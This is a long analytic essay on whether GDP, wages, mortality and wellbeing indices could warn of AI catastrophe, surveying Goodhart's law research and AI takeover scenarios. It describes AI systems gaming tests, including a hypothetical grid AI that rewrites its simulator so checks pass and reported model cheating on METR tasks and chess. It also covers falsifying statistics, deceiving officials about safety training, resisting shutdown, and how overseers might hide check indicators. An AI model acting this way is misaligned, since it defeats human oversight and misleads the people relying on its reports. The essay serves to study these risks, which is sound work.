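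The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 released about 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the largest spill in American history. While the oil was still flowing, economists at J.P. Morgan thought the spill might raise national GDP slightly, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Let's focus on what we do know* (2010). Commercial fishing in the Gulf made up only about 0.005 percent of GDP, and the clean-up seemed likely to add more to GDP than the losses would subtract. No one can confirm this forecast from the national accounts, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) could not separate the spill's effects from everything else in its data. The oil company BP later agreed to pay $20.8 billion in fines and damages, which had no net effect on gross domestic income because BEA recorded a payment to government and an equal fall in BP's profits.

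Local figures allow a better test. Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, compared jobs and wages in coastal counties with those in inland counties of the same states. In the five Louisiana parishes (counties) most involved in offshore oil, employment rose by 1.2 percent and average wages rose by about 2 percent. Industry groups and economists had predicted that Louisiana would lose tens of thousands of jobs, partly because the government also suspended deepwater drilling. On Florida's Gulf coast south of the Panhandle, where there was very little clean-up work, employment fell by 2.7 percent.

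The Florida result held in nearly all of Aldy's alternative calculations. The job gains in Louisiana were less certain, and in some calculations he could not distinguish them from zero. Either way, the employment figures for the oil parishes did not indicate a disaster.

Something similar happened in Alaska after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. *Labor Market Effects of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Hore and Carrington, 2011) found that employment and average earnings rose that year, when the clean-up was at its largest. The spill did not cause all of this growth. Boucher, Fried and colleagues, who analysed the state's labour statistics, reported that employment grew by 6.4 percent in 1989 but had already been growing by an average of 2.7 percent in the nine months before the spill. The growth rate had returned to its pre-spill level by early 1991 (Anchorage Daily News, *No,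 the Exxon Valdez oil spill did not bring Alaska out of recession*, 2017).

These spills were far smaller than the catastrophes the canary rationale is about, and a disaster large enough to ruin a country's food supply would surely raise food prices. But the spills show that jobs and wages can rise during a disaster, because people are paid to clean it up.

### Output per person after mass death

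Dividing output by population can make a disaster look like an improvement. If half the population dies, including half the workers, and capital stays the same, a Cobb-Douglas model with a labour share of two-thirds predicts that output falls by 37 percent, since 0.5^(2/3) = 0.63. Output per person rises by 26 percent, because 0.63 / 0.5 = 1.26, and wages rise by the same proportion. An AI required to keep GDP per head above a set minimum could therefore kill half the population without breaking that rule.

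The Black Death is the closest historical test. It killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348 and 1349 but left the land intact. Historians broadly agree that total output fell and that real wages rose over the following century, by many estimates roughly doubling by about 1450. The rise was slower than the formula implies. Prices at first rose along with pay, Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, and later outbreaks killed more people. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change in the example better than its size or speed.

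Hurricane Katrina had a similar effect on New Orleans in 2005. In research that Aldy summarises, payroll employment there fell by more than a third within months. But a year later, wages were higher and unemployment was fairly low, because the city had lost more workers than jobs.

### An economy that doesn't need people

Total output still fell after the Black Death because production depended on workers. AI could remove that dependence. Suppose machines can do any job as well as people can, and *L* counts the work of both. Suppose also that all capital survives and that someone or something keeps buying everything the machines produce.

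| Share of labour that machines supply | Fall in output if every human worker dies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 6.8% |
| 94% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

At 94 percent automation, the death of every human worker would lower output by about as much as Covid-19 did. At 99 percent, ordinary growth could hide the loss. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that a fully automated economy might grow almost as fast as its computing power, a rate they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. At 20 percent annual growth, the economy would make up a 0.7 percent loss in about two weeks. An AI that had to keep GDP within 5 percent of its baseline could kill everyone and stay within the limit.

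The most doubtful assumption is that demand holds up. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and that spending would fall if they died. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an economy where machines do all the fishing and coconut picking. The owners want only 200 items between them, and the former workers have no wages to spend. Most of the machines stand idle, though together they could produce 10,000 items. Output in that economy would collapse, so the fall in GDP would serve as a warning.

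Kulveit and colleagues describe how demand could continue without human customers. AI systems would control a growing share of resources and spend them on their own operations, such as vast computing infrastructure. In the milder version, people remain wealthy through investments or government payments but lose their influence over what the economy produces, while rapid growth hides the change. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets stop supplying some necessities, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

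Kulveit and colleagues argue that past societies had a safeguard, because a system that failed to support its people eventually lost their work and collapsed. They argue from incentives that AI would remove this safeguard, and no economy has come close to testing that claim. If they are right, wages might give little warning. In a simplified path they illustrate, wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

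Growiec and Prettner compare several futures after an AI takeover. In the best, which they call "cornucopia", the AI's goals include human flourishing and the economy grows very fast. In others, humanity dies out, either immediately or later. Delayed extinction is harder to detect because the risk builds up unnoticed until a chance event or a new AI capability triggers extinction. Until then, output, mortality and life satisfaction could all look much as they would in cornucopia.

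### The "ghost GDP" scenario

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay by Citrini Research and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, attracted attention on Wall Street in February 2026 with a related argument. It imagines a scenario in which companies replace office workers so fast that nobody can afford the companies' products. Share prices fall by 38 percent, and displaced workers can't repay their loans. The essay uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

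Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) questioned whether companies could cut staff so quickly, and whether the government would do so little about rising unemployment. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal saying the essay showed ignorance of basic macroeconomics.

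Even if the scenario came true, unemployment, household spending, loan defaults and share prices would all show the damage, so only someone watching GDP alone would miss it. All output in the national accounts is somebody's income, so "ghost" output is mostly income that goes to the owners of computers instead of workers.

### What a count of deaths would catch

A defender of the canary rationale can accept all this and reply that GDP was meant to be used alongside other indicators. If machines did 99 percent of the work, the death of every worker would barely change output, but it would still show up in mortality and population figures. Death counts are also sensitive to smaller disasters. About 60,000 people die in the United States in a typical week, so a disaster that killed one American in a thousand within a month would more than double that month's deaths, while the loss of workers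 would lower output by less than 0.1 percent.

This reply works for sudden mass death, provided deaths are reported honestly and soon enough, but it doesn't cover harms that leave people alive. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in their worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, which receive food and shelter from a system they neither understand nor influence. Life expectancy could rise under such conditions. Reported life satisfaction might rise too, because AI could supply captivating virtual worlds and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind.

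Damage to nature also doesn't show up in mortality figures until it affects food, water or health, and a growing risk of extinction doesn't show up while it is still building. The most serious gap is that these figures wouldn't reflect a permanent loss of human control until it caused deaths, by which time people might no longer be able to respond. Measures of human influence are meant to fill this gap, but most have no track record.

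### Falls in GDP without a disaster

GDP might also fall because automation is improving. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* models an economy where companies can produce goods using machines and workers together or machines alone. As the automated method improves, companies move machines to it. This leaves workers with less equipment, so they produce less and their wages fall. Some then work fewer hours or stop working. For a while, the lost labour can reduce output by more than the better automation increases it.

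If people initially work half as much as they could, output falls by about 8 percent, twice the fall in the 2008 recession. Solving the model's equations for the lowest point gives a 29 percent fall in wages and a 41 percent fall in hours worked. Output returns to its starting level just as the last worker stops working, and grows from then on. All this happens in a model with efficient, competitive markets. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same author, argued that automation could lower output if a few AI companies dominated the market.

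Whether an alarm would be false here depends on who owns the machines. If workers owned a share, they might consume a little less but have much more free time. In the model they own none, so lower wages hurt them. According to the post, a temporary fall in GDP could also cut tax revenue and destabilise governments.

The author does not offer the model as a forecast. The number of machines in it is fixed, although high profits would lead owners to build more. One commenter also expected people to work more as automation approached, to save money before their labour lost its value.

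### The effect of falling prices

GDP weights goods by their prices, so a good that becomes very cheap loses most of its weight. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gives the example of an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, at $1 per unit. A year later, a new technique has cut the price of brass to 10 cents and people produce 15 units of it, while the price and output of apples are unchanged.

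| Prices used | Output in first year | Output in second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own prices | $6.00 | $4.50 | −25% |
| First year's prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | +200% |
| Second year's prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | +36% |

An alarm based on output at current prices would register a 25 percent fall in an economy that has lost nothing and gained twelve units of brass. Statisticians avoid this by holding prices constant, but measured growth then depends on which year's prices they use. Since 1996, BEA has calculated growth between neighbouring years using both years' prices, then linked the results in a chain. In the apples and brass example, this method gives growth of about 102 percent.

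Chaining reduces the problem, but a sudden breakthrough can still make GDP misleading. One reader of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* imagined a very cheap pill that gives everyone 30 more years of healthy life. Sales of the pill would add little to GDP, while much of the healthcare industry would collapse, so the economy might appear to shrink.

Another reader defended the weighting. If a good has become so plentiful that one more unit is worth little, GDP is right to give that unit little weight. This is a sound defence for small changes, but price weights can't show how much a very large change is worth. Axios notes that broadcast television transformed family life but entered the statistics only through sales of sets and advertising. (Confusingly, it uses "ghost GDP" for gains like these, which are missing from the figures.)

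### Whether the warning would come too late

An indicator can give a correct warning too late for people to act on it. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that people could reach a "point of no return", where they have lost most of their ability to reduce AI risk, before the world economy speeds up. Improvements in AI would cause both events, but each may require different AI abilities and take a different length of time.

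Before AI could speed up the world economy, it would have to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies would have to design products and build factories. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for that, but it could still direct a political faction. It might not even need to seize power. If its safety training had failed, it could persuade officials that the training had worked and that the people calling for more safeguards were paranoid.

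Kokotajlo writes about GDP as a measure of AI's progress, but the argument also applies to indicators used to warn of harm. Nobody dies and no factory closes on the day that officials accept a faulty safety scheme, so the indicators would not move that day.

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. World output did not start growing much faster until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy and accepts that faster growth might come first. The example also shows the value of counting people. Conquest and imported diseases killed most of the indigenous population of the Americas, so a census there would have revealed a catastrophe long before 1700, even though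 world output stayed on its usual path.

Statistics also take time to compile. The first official estimate of American output for the first quarter of 2020 came out on 29 April, when Covid-19 had killed some 60,000 Americans. First estimates can also be badly wrong. In January 2009, BEA estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the previous quarter, but it later revised the figure to more than 8 percent. Death counts are available sooner, but those for the latest weeks are too low until the remaining death certificates come in. In much of Africa, the authorities never register most deaths.

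An alarm inside an AI's objective would avoid publication delays but, like Dalrymple's features, would miss any harm that came after the period its forecasts covered.

### Testing indicators against past disasters

Researchers could settle part of this disagreement with historical data. They would choose a set of indicators and alarm thresholds, apply them to a long list of disasters, and record which alarms would have sounded and how soon. They would also count false alarms in ordinary years. They would set the thresholds on one group of disasters and test them on another, to avoid fitting the alarm to cases they already knew.

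The test would have to use the figures available at the time, since later revisions make an alarm look better than it was. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives American economic statistics as agencies first published them, which would help with recent cases.

Four disasters are too few for a proper test, but they show what the results might look like.

| Disaster | Jobs or total output | Average wages | Deaths |
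|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, England | Output fell | Rose over the following century | Rose enormously |
| Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans | Jobs fell by more than a third | Higher a year later | Rose |
| Deepwater Horizon, Louisiana oil parishes | Jobs rose by 1.2% | Rose by about 2% | Eleven rig workers died, too few to show in the statistics |
| Covid-19, United States | Output fell by nearly 4% | Rose at first, because many low-paid workers lost their jobs | Rose sharply |

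An alarm triggered by a fall in average wages would have missed at least three of the four disasters. Tracking deaths would have detected all of them except the oil spill, which would have shown up in job numbers for the worst-affected part of Florida.

Past disasters all struck economies that needed human workers, so they can't show how indicators would behave in an economy that didn't. Researchers could study that case in simulations like those that test AI tax planners. The researchers could let machines take over more of the work, then either remove some of the people or keep everyone alive and transfer their decisions to machines. Repeating this with different assumptions about who buys the output would show when GDP still responds to the loss of people, and whether any indicator responds when people lose control but stay alive.

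## Would the indicators stay accurate once an AI optimises them?

In the disasters described so far, the indicators mostly moved as a by-product of events. An AI with an indicator in its objective would have a reason to move it deliberately. If the indicator were GDP, the AI could raise output while harming things GDP doesn't count, which would leave the figure correct but a poor guide to welfare. It could also interfere with the accounts, which would make the figure wrong.

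### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four ways a proxy and a goal diverge: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy never tracks its goal perfectly. Suppose an AI compares social programmes by their effect on reported life satisfaction, and half of the variation in the results reflects real differences while half is chance. The top programme probably had good luck as well as merit. It is still the best choice available, but if it scored two points above the average, the best estimate of its true advantage is one point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest variant to deal with, because an AI can correct for luck using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating an estimate on evidence.

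In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Today, countries with longer life expectancy also tend to have healthier people. An AI that raised life expectancy to 130 might do it by keeping unconscious patients alive on machines for decades. Nobody has data on such a society, so nobody could predict this failure from the existing correlation. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as harder to anticipate, since a system's behaviour can change sharply when it optimises more strongly than before.

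Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Electricity use rises with prosperity because prosperous people run more factories and appliances. An AI could increase electricity use by heating empty buildings, which would make nobody better off. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are long, but learning to write longer answers doesn't by itself make a model's answers better.

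Adversarial Goodhart requires somebody who wants to manipulate the proxy. For example, a government that fears blame for a high death toll can delay death certificates or record a different cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover this variant because its models were not powerful enough to attempt such manipulation. It advised caution in applying its results to models that were powerful enough. In 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed some of its tasks, so that caution now applies.

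Designers can correct for luck with statistics and check causal links with experiments. Extremal and adversarial failures are more dangerous because tests on weaker systems provide little evidence about them. These failures appear mainly once a system can reach unfamiliar situations or deceive its overseers.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

Suppose a country has ten units of effort to divide between paid work, *s*₁, and unpaid care for children, neighbours and old people, *s*₂. GDP counts the paid work and leaves out nearly all the care. Welfare is √*s*₁ + √*s*₂, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. An AI takes over when *s*₁ is 2 and makes *s*₁ as large as possible.

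| Paid work, *s*₁ (measured) | Unpaid care, *s*₂ (unmeasured) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | **4.47** |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The measured number rises at every step, but the country's welfare rises only until *s*₁ reaches 5. At 8, welfare is back where it started, and the final unit lowers it by more than three times as much as the first three units raised it.

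Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the AI's objective covers only some of them, and increasing any attribute uses up limited resources. If the AI settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute will be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could lower one slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured attribute, and score higher.

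That minimum could still be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which welfare ends up below any given level. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns like those in the table usually meet this condition. Second, at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, the result applies to every incomplete objective that rises with the attributes it measures, and to every method of optimising it.

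Unpaid care can't fall below zero, so welfare in the table never drops below 3.16. But suppose *s*₂ is the state of the environment, which can become negative as damage builds up, and welfare is −e^(−*s*₁) − e^(−*s*₂). The highest possible welfare is then just below zero. An AI that maximises *s*₁ leaves welfare at about −148 if *s*₂ can fall to −5, and at about −22,000 if it can fall to −10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's wellbeing, and welfare is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the sum of the squares of the four values cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system optimises revenue and engagement quality, the total can rise to 20, when all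 four equal 5, but it then falls to about 14 as optimisation continues. Other pairs of attributes also fail eventually, so choosing a different pair doesn't solve the problem.

The model leaves out an important protection because it assumes that an unmeasured attribute only uses up resources and never helps to produce anything measured. Workers who are sick, exhausted or afraid produce less, so an AI that maximised GDP would have some reason to look after them for as long as it needed their work. Automation would remove this protection, just as it would remove the fall in output after mass deaths.

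### Remedies within the model

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to forbid the AI to change the unmeasured attributes, so that any rise in the measured ones is a real gain. Armstrong and Levinstein's impact penalty has the same aim. In the example, however, all ten units of effort are in use, so an AI that had to leave care at 8 could not raise paid work at all. The remedy helps only when there are idle resources or better methods to find. It also requires the AI to avoid changing a large number of things that nobody has listed.

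The other remedy is for people to revise the objective regularly. At the start of the example, an extra unit of paid work is worth twice as much as an extra unit of care, so the AI should pursue paid work. Once the two are worth the same, at *s*₁ = 5, people should change the objective or stop the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the AI could be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of care for a tiny gain in paid work, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. People must also remain able to change the objective. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but it needs the assumptions of both.

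### When maximising a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that optimising a proxy often ends badly but thinks the main theorem doesn't explain why. The theorem shows only that a society would be worse off if some unmeasured attribute could fall far enough, not that any particular society will be. It also doesn't apply to any measure of welfare with a worst possible value, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

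He proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's world. If so, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition depends only on which worlds are better than others, so applying it doesn't require an exact scale of welfare.

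Actual Balance holds in the table because the best world without any care scores 3.16, below the starting score of 4.24. But a very poor country might use only two of its ten units, one for paid work and one for care, for a welfare score of 2. Maximising paid work would still destroy all care there, yet it would raise welfare to 3.16. This fits ordinary experience with GDP, which is a more useful goal where people are hungry than where most have enough.

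Neth also suggests measuring how much using a proxy reduces welfare. In the example, the loss is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31 compared with the best possible world, and 1.08 compared with the starting point. If the government could learn to measure and maximise true welfare while losing less than 1.31 in the process, that would be better than letting the AI maximise GDP.

His results are about the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. Short-run gains are still possible, and he accepts that people sometimes use proxies to make things better. A government that can change course every few years may therefore do well with a proxy that would be dangerous for an AI pursuing it without limit.

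### How much optimisation is too much?

The danger of optimising a proxy depends partly on the size of its errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the frequency of very large errors matters most. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form is more likely when large errors are frequent.

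Suppose one plan in 10,000 would make life expectancy appear 50 years longer than it is, and no plan could really raise it by nearly that much. An AI that considers 100 plans has a 1 percent chance of finding such a plan. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 100,000 it is almost certain to find one, which it will then choose. An indicator that works well with a weak system can therefore fail with a strong one. The example also suggests that an audit that catches a few enormous errors could protect an indicator better than one that slightly improves its average accuracy.

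Even a small mistake in the objective can keep an AI from pursuing the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give some reward for a means as well as for the end it serves. Suppose an AI earns 100 points each time it reaches the real goal, but needs 1,000 steps to reach it again, an average of 0.1 points per step. If it also earns 5 points for every step it spends at an intermediate stage, it will stay there forever and never reach the goal. National income is also a means, so an index that rewards income for its own sake, alongside the health and security it buys, could lead an AI to accumulate income and never spend it.

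Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that a trained system will always differ from what its developers intended, because developers can't write their intentions down exactly and training on finite data, with finite computing power and a finite model, doesn't fully satisfy even the written objective. Whether these gaps become harmful under strong optimisation depends on the distribution of large errors. Nobody can calculate that distribution without a formal description of the true goal, so nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation will become harmful. They add that capable systems would have reasons to resist correction, so passing that point could mean an irreversible loss of control.

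The argument is strongest on uncertainty. Its claim that the harmful regime is a plausible default is weaker, because the mathematical results behind it cover particular families of distributions, and nobody knows whether the errors in a real objective belong to one of them. Maier and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting the model's capacity, but a developer who can't locate the point where further optimisation becomes harmful can't tell how much margin is enough.

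Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how much information a safe objective would need. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is much worse than what an AI acting at random would cause. They show that a very capable AI with a fixed objective will tend to cause such an outcome unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about people's preferences. Describing a single outcome in detail might take terabytes, and the designers would need to describe perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, since most turn out to be unattainable. A wellbeing index with six weights and a few pages of definitions contains far less information than that.

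Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate rests on a strong assumption. In their basic model, you can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. Real preferences are much more regular. For example, anyone who thinks a million deaths terrible will think two million worse. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and still expect the requirement to be very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

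They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers provide, there is some objective and some limited level of capability at which the AI does better than the starting point. The proof doesn't show how to find that level.

### Can anyone test the extreme case?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) states an extreme version of Goodhart's law: virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would lead to human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether this is true, but examines what a formal model would need to help settle the question.

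The usual argument for this version has four steps. People can't specify their values perfectly. An AI with an imperfect goal has reasons to take the world apart for resources. People need that world to survive. A powerful enough AI can get around any restriction on its actions. To test the argument, a model must be able to represent each step. It can't treat "human" and "harm" as basic terms, because part of the question is how hard they are to define. The AI in the model must be able to dismantle nearly anything, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The AI must also have some way around its restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, attacking the restriction directly or doing something its designers had not foreseen.

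The AI Economist, Salesforce's simulated economy, would fail this test because its planner can only change taxes and its workers can't die. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model represents the attributes people value as ready-made numbers, so it can't show how hard they are to define. A rigorous proof also requires a model simple enough for experts to work out the best strategy, and each added condition makes that harder. The real world meets all the other conditions but is far too complicated for such a proof. Testing directly by experiment would be unsafe because it would mean building the dangerous system.

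Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it exists. They leave open the possibility of studying parts of the problem separately. This seems the more promising route for indicators, because researchers can test whether an AI falsifies a simulated death register without first settling whether every goal leads to extinction.

### "You get what you measure"

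The first part of AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, titled "You get what you measure", describes how this could happen gradually across a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, and much less well for goals such as helping the voter decide wisely. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens this gap. For example, Christiano says it is easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help people live well, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

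He expects the proxies to work at first. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints begins by reducing crime, but eventually finds it easier to hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. People notice some of these problems and improve the measures. As society becomes more complex, machines also take over the work of improving them, and judge success by measures of their own. People may really grow richer for a time. No single event would raise an alarm, and informed observers may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

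The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this is a familiar problem in economics. Employers, shareholders and clients have always relied on agents who know more than they do and have different interests. He saw nothing in the research on such relationships to suggest that the losses grow out of control as agents become more intelligent. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson found that the models in this research rarely include an agent far more capable than the person it works for. The research therefore gives little support to either side.

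Another objection is that AI could improve measurements as well as manipulate them. Cheap interviews, better sensors and automatic checks of official records might make some important things measurable for the first time. This would help most with facts that somebody can eventually verify, such as whether a river is clean. It would help less with whether people are living well, because their own answers are the main evidence and a persuasive AI could influence those answers.

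Christiano's essay is a forecast based on incentives and contains no data. Its strength is that each step has an ordinary human precedent. We can only guess how fast the gap will widen and whether institutions can keep up.

### When the AI controls the reading

An AI that controls the measurement can improve an indicator without changing the conditions the indicator is meant to measure. Marklund and colleagues describe a case in which an AI games one indicator and falsifies another. The AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective counts power cuts and results on simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which actually reduces the number of cuts but also increases the unmeasured risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then rewrites the simulator so that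 the tests still pass.

Overseers could detect the danger from the loosened thresholds by counting near misses or inspecting the equipment. Further simulated tests would not reveal that the AI had rewritten the simulator, because it could rewrite those tests too. Overseers would need a copy of the simulator that the AI could not access.

Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that their scheme has to stop an AI before it is powerful enough to set the scheme's variables at will. This is plausible for billions of variables scattered around the world, because controlling them all would be a vast undertaking.

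To control official figures for GDP, mortality and life satisfaction, an AI might only need access to the computers of one or two statistical agencies, which takes far less power than ruling a country. A loose definition makes an indicator even easier to control. For example, if the Shanghai exchange's closing numbers are defined as the signal on a particular wire, an AI could control the wire without touching the exchange.

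### Evidence from governments, Facebook and current AI

Governments already distort their own indicators. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth that countries reported with changes in their night-time lights, which satellites record from space. The same increase in light came with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstated annual growth by roughly 35 percent. At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 2 percent a year would report 2.7 percent, and after 20 years it would claim total growth of 70 percent instead of 49.

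Martínez tested many innocent explanations for why lights and output might be related differently in autocracies, such as a different mix of industries, and none accounted for the gap. The gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, including in years of low growth and after a country became too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid. The study is good evidence that an incentive can distort a major national statistic for decades. It also shows that an outside measure can expose the distortion, at least when nobody had a reason to manipulate that measure too.

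In 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to optimise "meaningful social interactions", a proxy for wellbeing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that a like then earned a post one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment 30. The metric could therefore reward a post for making people angry, since one long, furious comment earned more points than 29 likes.

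Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. According to the documents, one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative as a result. Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. The Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, resisted extending one fix because it might reduce the metric. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing since long before it existed. The documents show people changing their behaviour to suit the formula, and a company protecting a proxy after its staff had found faults in it, but they don't include an experiment that isolates the metric's effect on society.

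Current AI systems can also make a measurement almost unusable by cheating. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the tasks on which the model had cheated. Maier and colleagues recount that other reasoning models have exploited flaws in a chess program to register wins they could not achieve by legal play.

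These tests used computer tasks, and the model and the scoring often shared a machine. A national death register is much better protected, because it depends on doctors, relatives and local officials in thousands of places. But METR knew about the cheating and could calculate the results in several ways. If an AI successfully falsified a statistic, its overseers would have only one figure and no sign that it was false.

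### More indicators, hidden indicators and weaker optimisation

One response to these problems is to use many different indicators. Neth agrees that doing well on a set of proxies is safer than relying on one, but points out that the set can still omit something important. How much the omission matters depends on whether other things can make up for it.

Suppose welfare is the sum of the square roots of 100 attributes, and an AI has 500 units of effort to divide among them. If the AI maximised the same sum over only 99 attributes, it would reduce the last one to zero, but welfare would be only 0.5 percent lower than if each attribute got five units. If welfare were instead the geometric mean of the 100 attributes, welfare would fall to zero. A long list of indicators therefore protects well against ordinary omissions, but it must include everything people can't live without. Survival can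 be included because deaths are recorded, but human control over the future might be left out because it has no established measure.

Using a variety of indicators also makes falsification harder, as the satellite data show, as long as the measures stay independent. Night-time light would be a poor indicator once an AI had a reason to raise it, because leaving street lamps on costs far less than making an economy grow.

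Overseers could also withhold some indicators from the AI and use them only as a check. Suppose there are 20 possible indicators, the AI can falsify 15 of them, and the overseers secretly check three at random. The AI would escape detection about 40 percent of the time, or 13 percent if they checked six. If it could falsify all 20, checking more would not help.

It is difficult to hide from an AI which indicators will be used to check it. Governments publish most of their statistics, and a capable AI could guess which ones its overseers would consult. Developers could also make a hidden indicator unreliable by retraining the AI whenever the indicator looked bad, because this would select for good scores on that indicator too.

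The remaining reply is to optimise less. In the example of paid work and care, stopping anywhere between *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₁ = 8 leaves the country better off than before. Developers already limit optimisation by ending training early or by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself. But somebody who sees only GDP can't tell whether *s*₁ is 5, which is within that range, or 9, which is outside it.

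Neth proposes stopping the AI when welfare starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether welfare is rising or falling, not its exact level. He accepts that even this can be hard, because the damage may appear late, something else may have caused it, and the AI may resist being switched off. He thinks the approach suits public policy, where governments can often reverse a decision, and that solving the shutdown problem is easier than writing a perfect objective.

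How fast the AI acts may then matter as much as which indicator it optimises. If it shifted one unit of effort from care to paid work every month, it would reach *s*₁ = 10 after eight months, before the results of a yearly survey of unpaid care arrived. If it shifted one unit a year, the survey would show a decline in overall welfare in the fourth year, when *s*₁ was 6 and the country was still better off than at the start.

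## Can a few numbers stand for a society?

Even an accurate indicator that nobody manipulates leaves out most of what happens in a society. Any summary must, because no government could act on every detail of ten million lives. Critics object that indicators leave out many of the things people care about most. Sagar and Najam (1998), for example, wrote that the Human Development Index (HDI), the best-known alternative to GDP, "fails to capture the essence of the world it seeks to portray".

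### Trade-offs inside the Human Development Index

The index multiplies scores for health, education and income, then takes the cube root:

HDI = (*H* × *E* × *S*)^(1/3)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the three scores as

*H* = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

*E* = ½ × (expected years of schooling / 18 + mean years of schooling / 15)

*S* = (ln *y* − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

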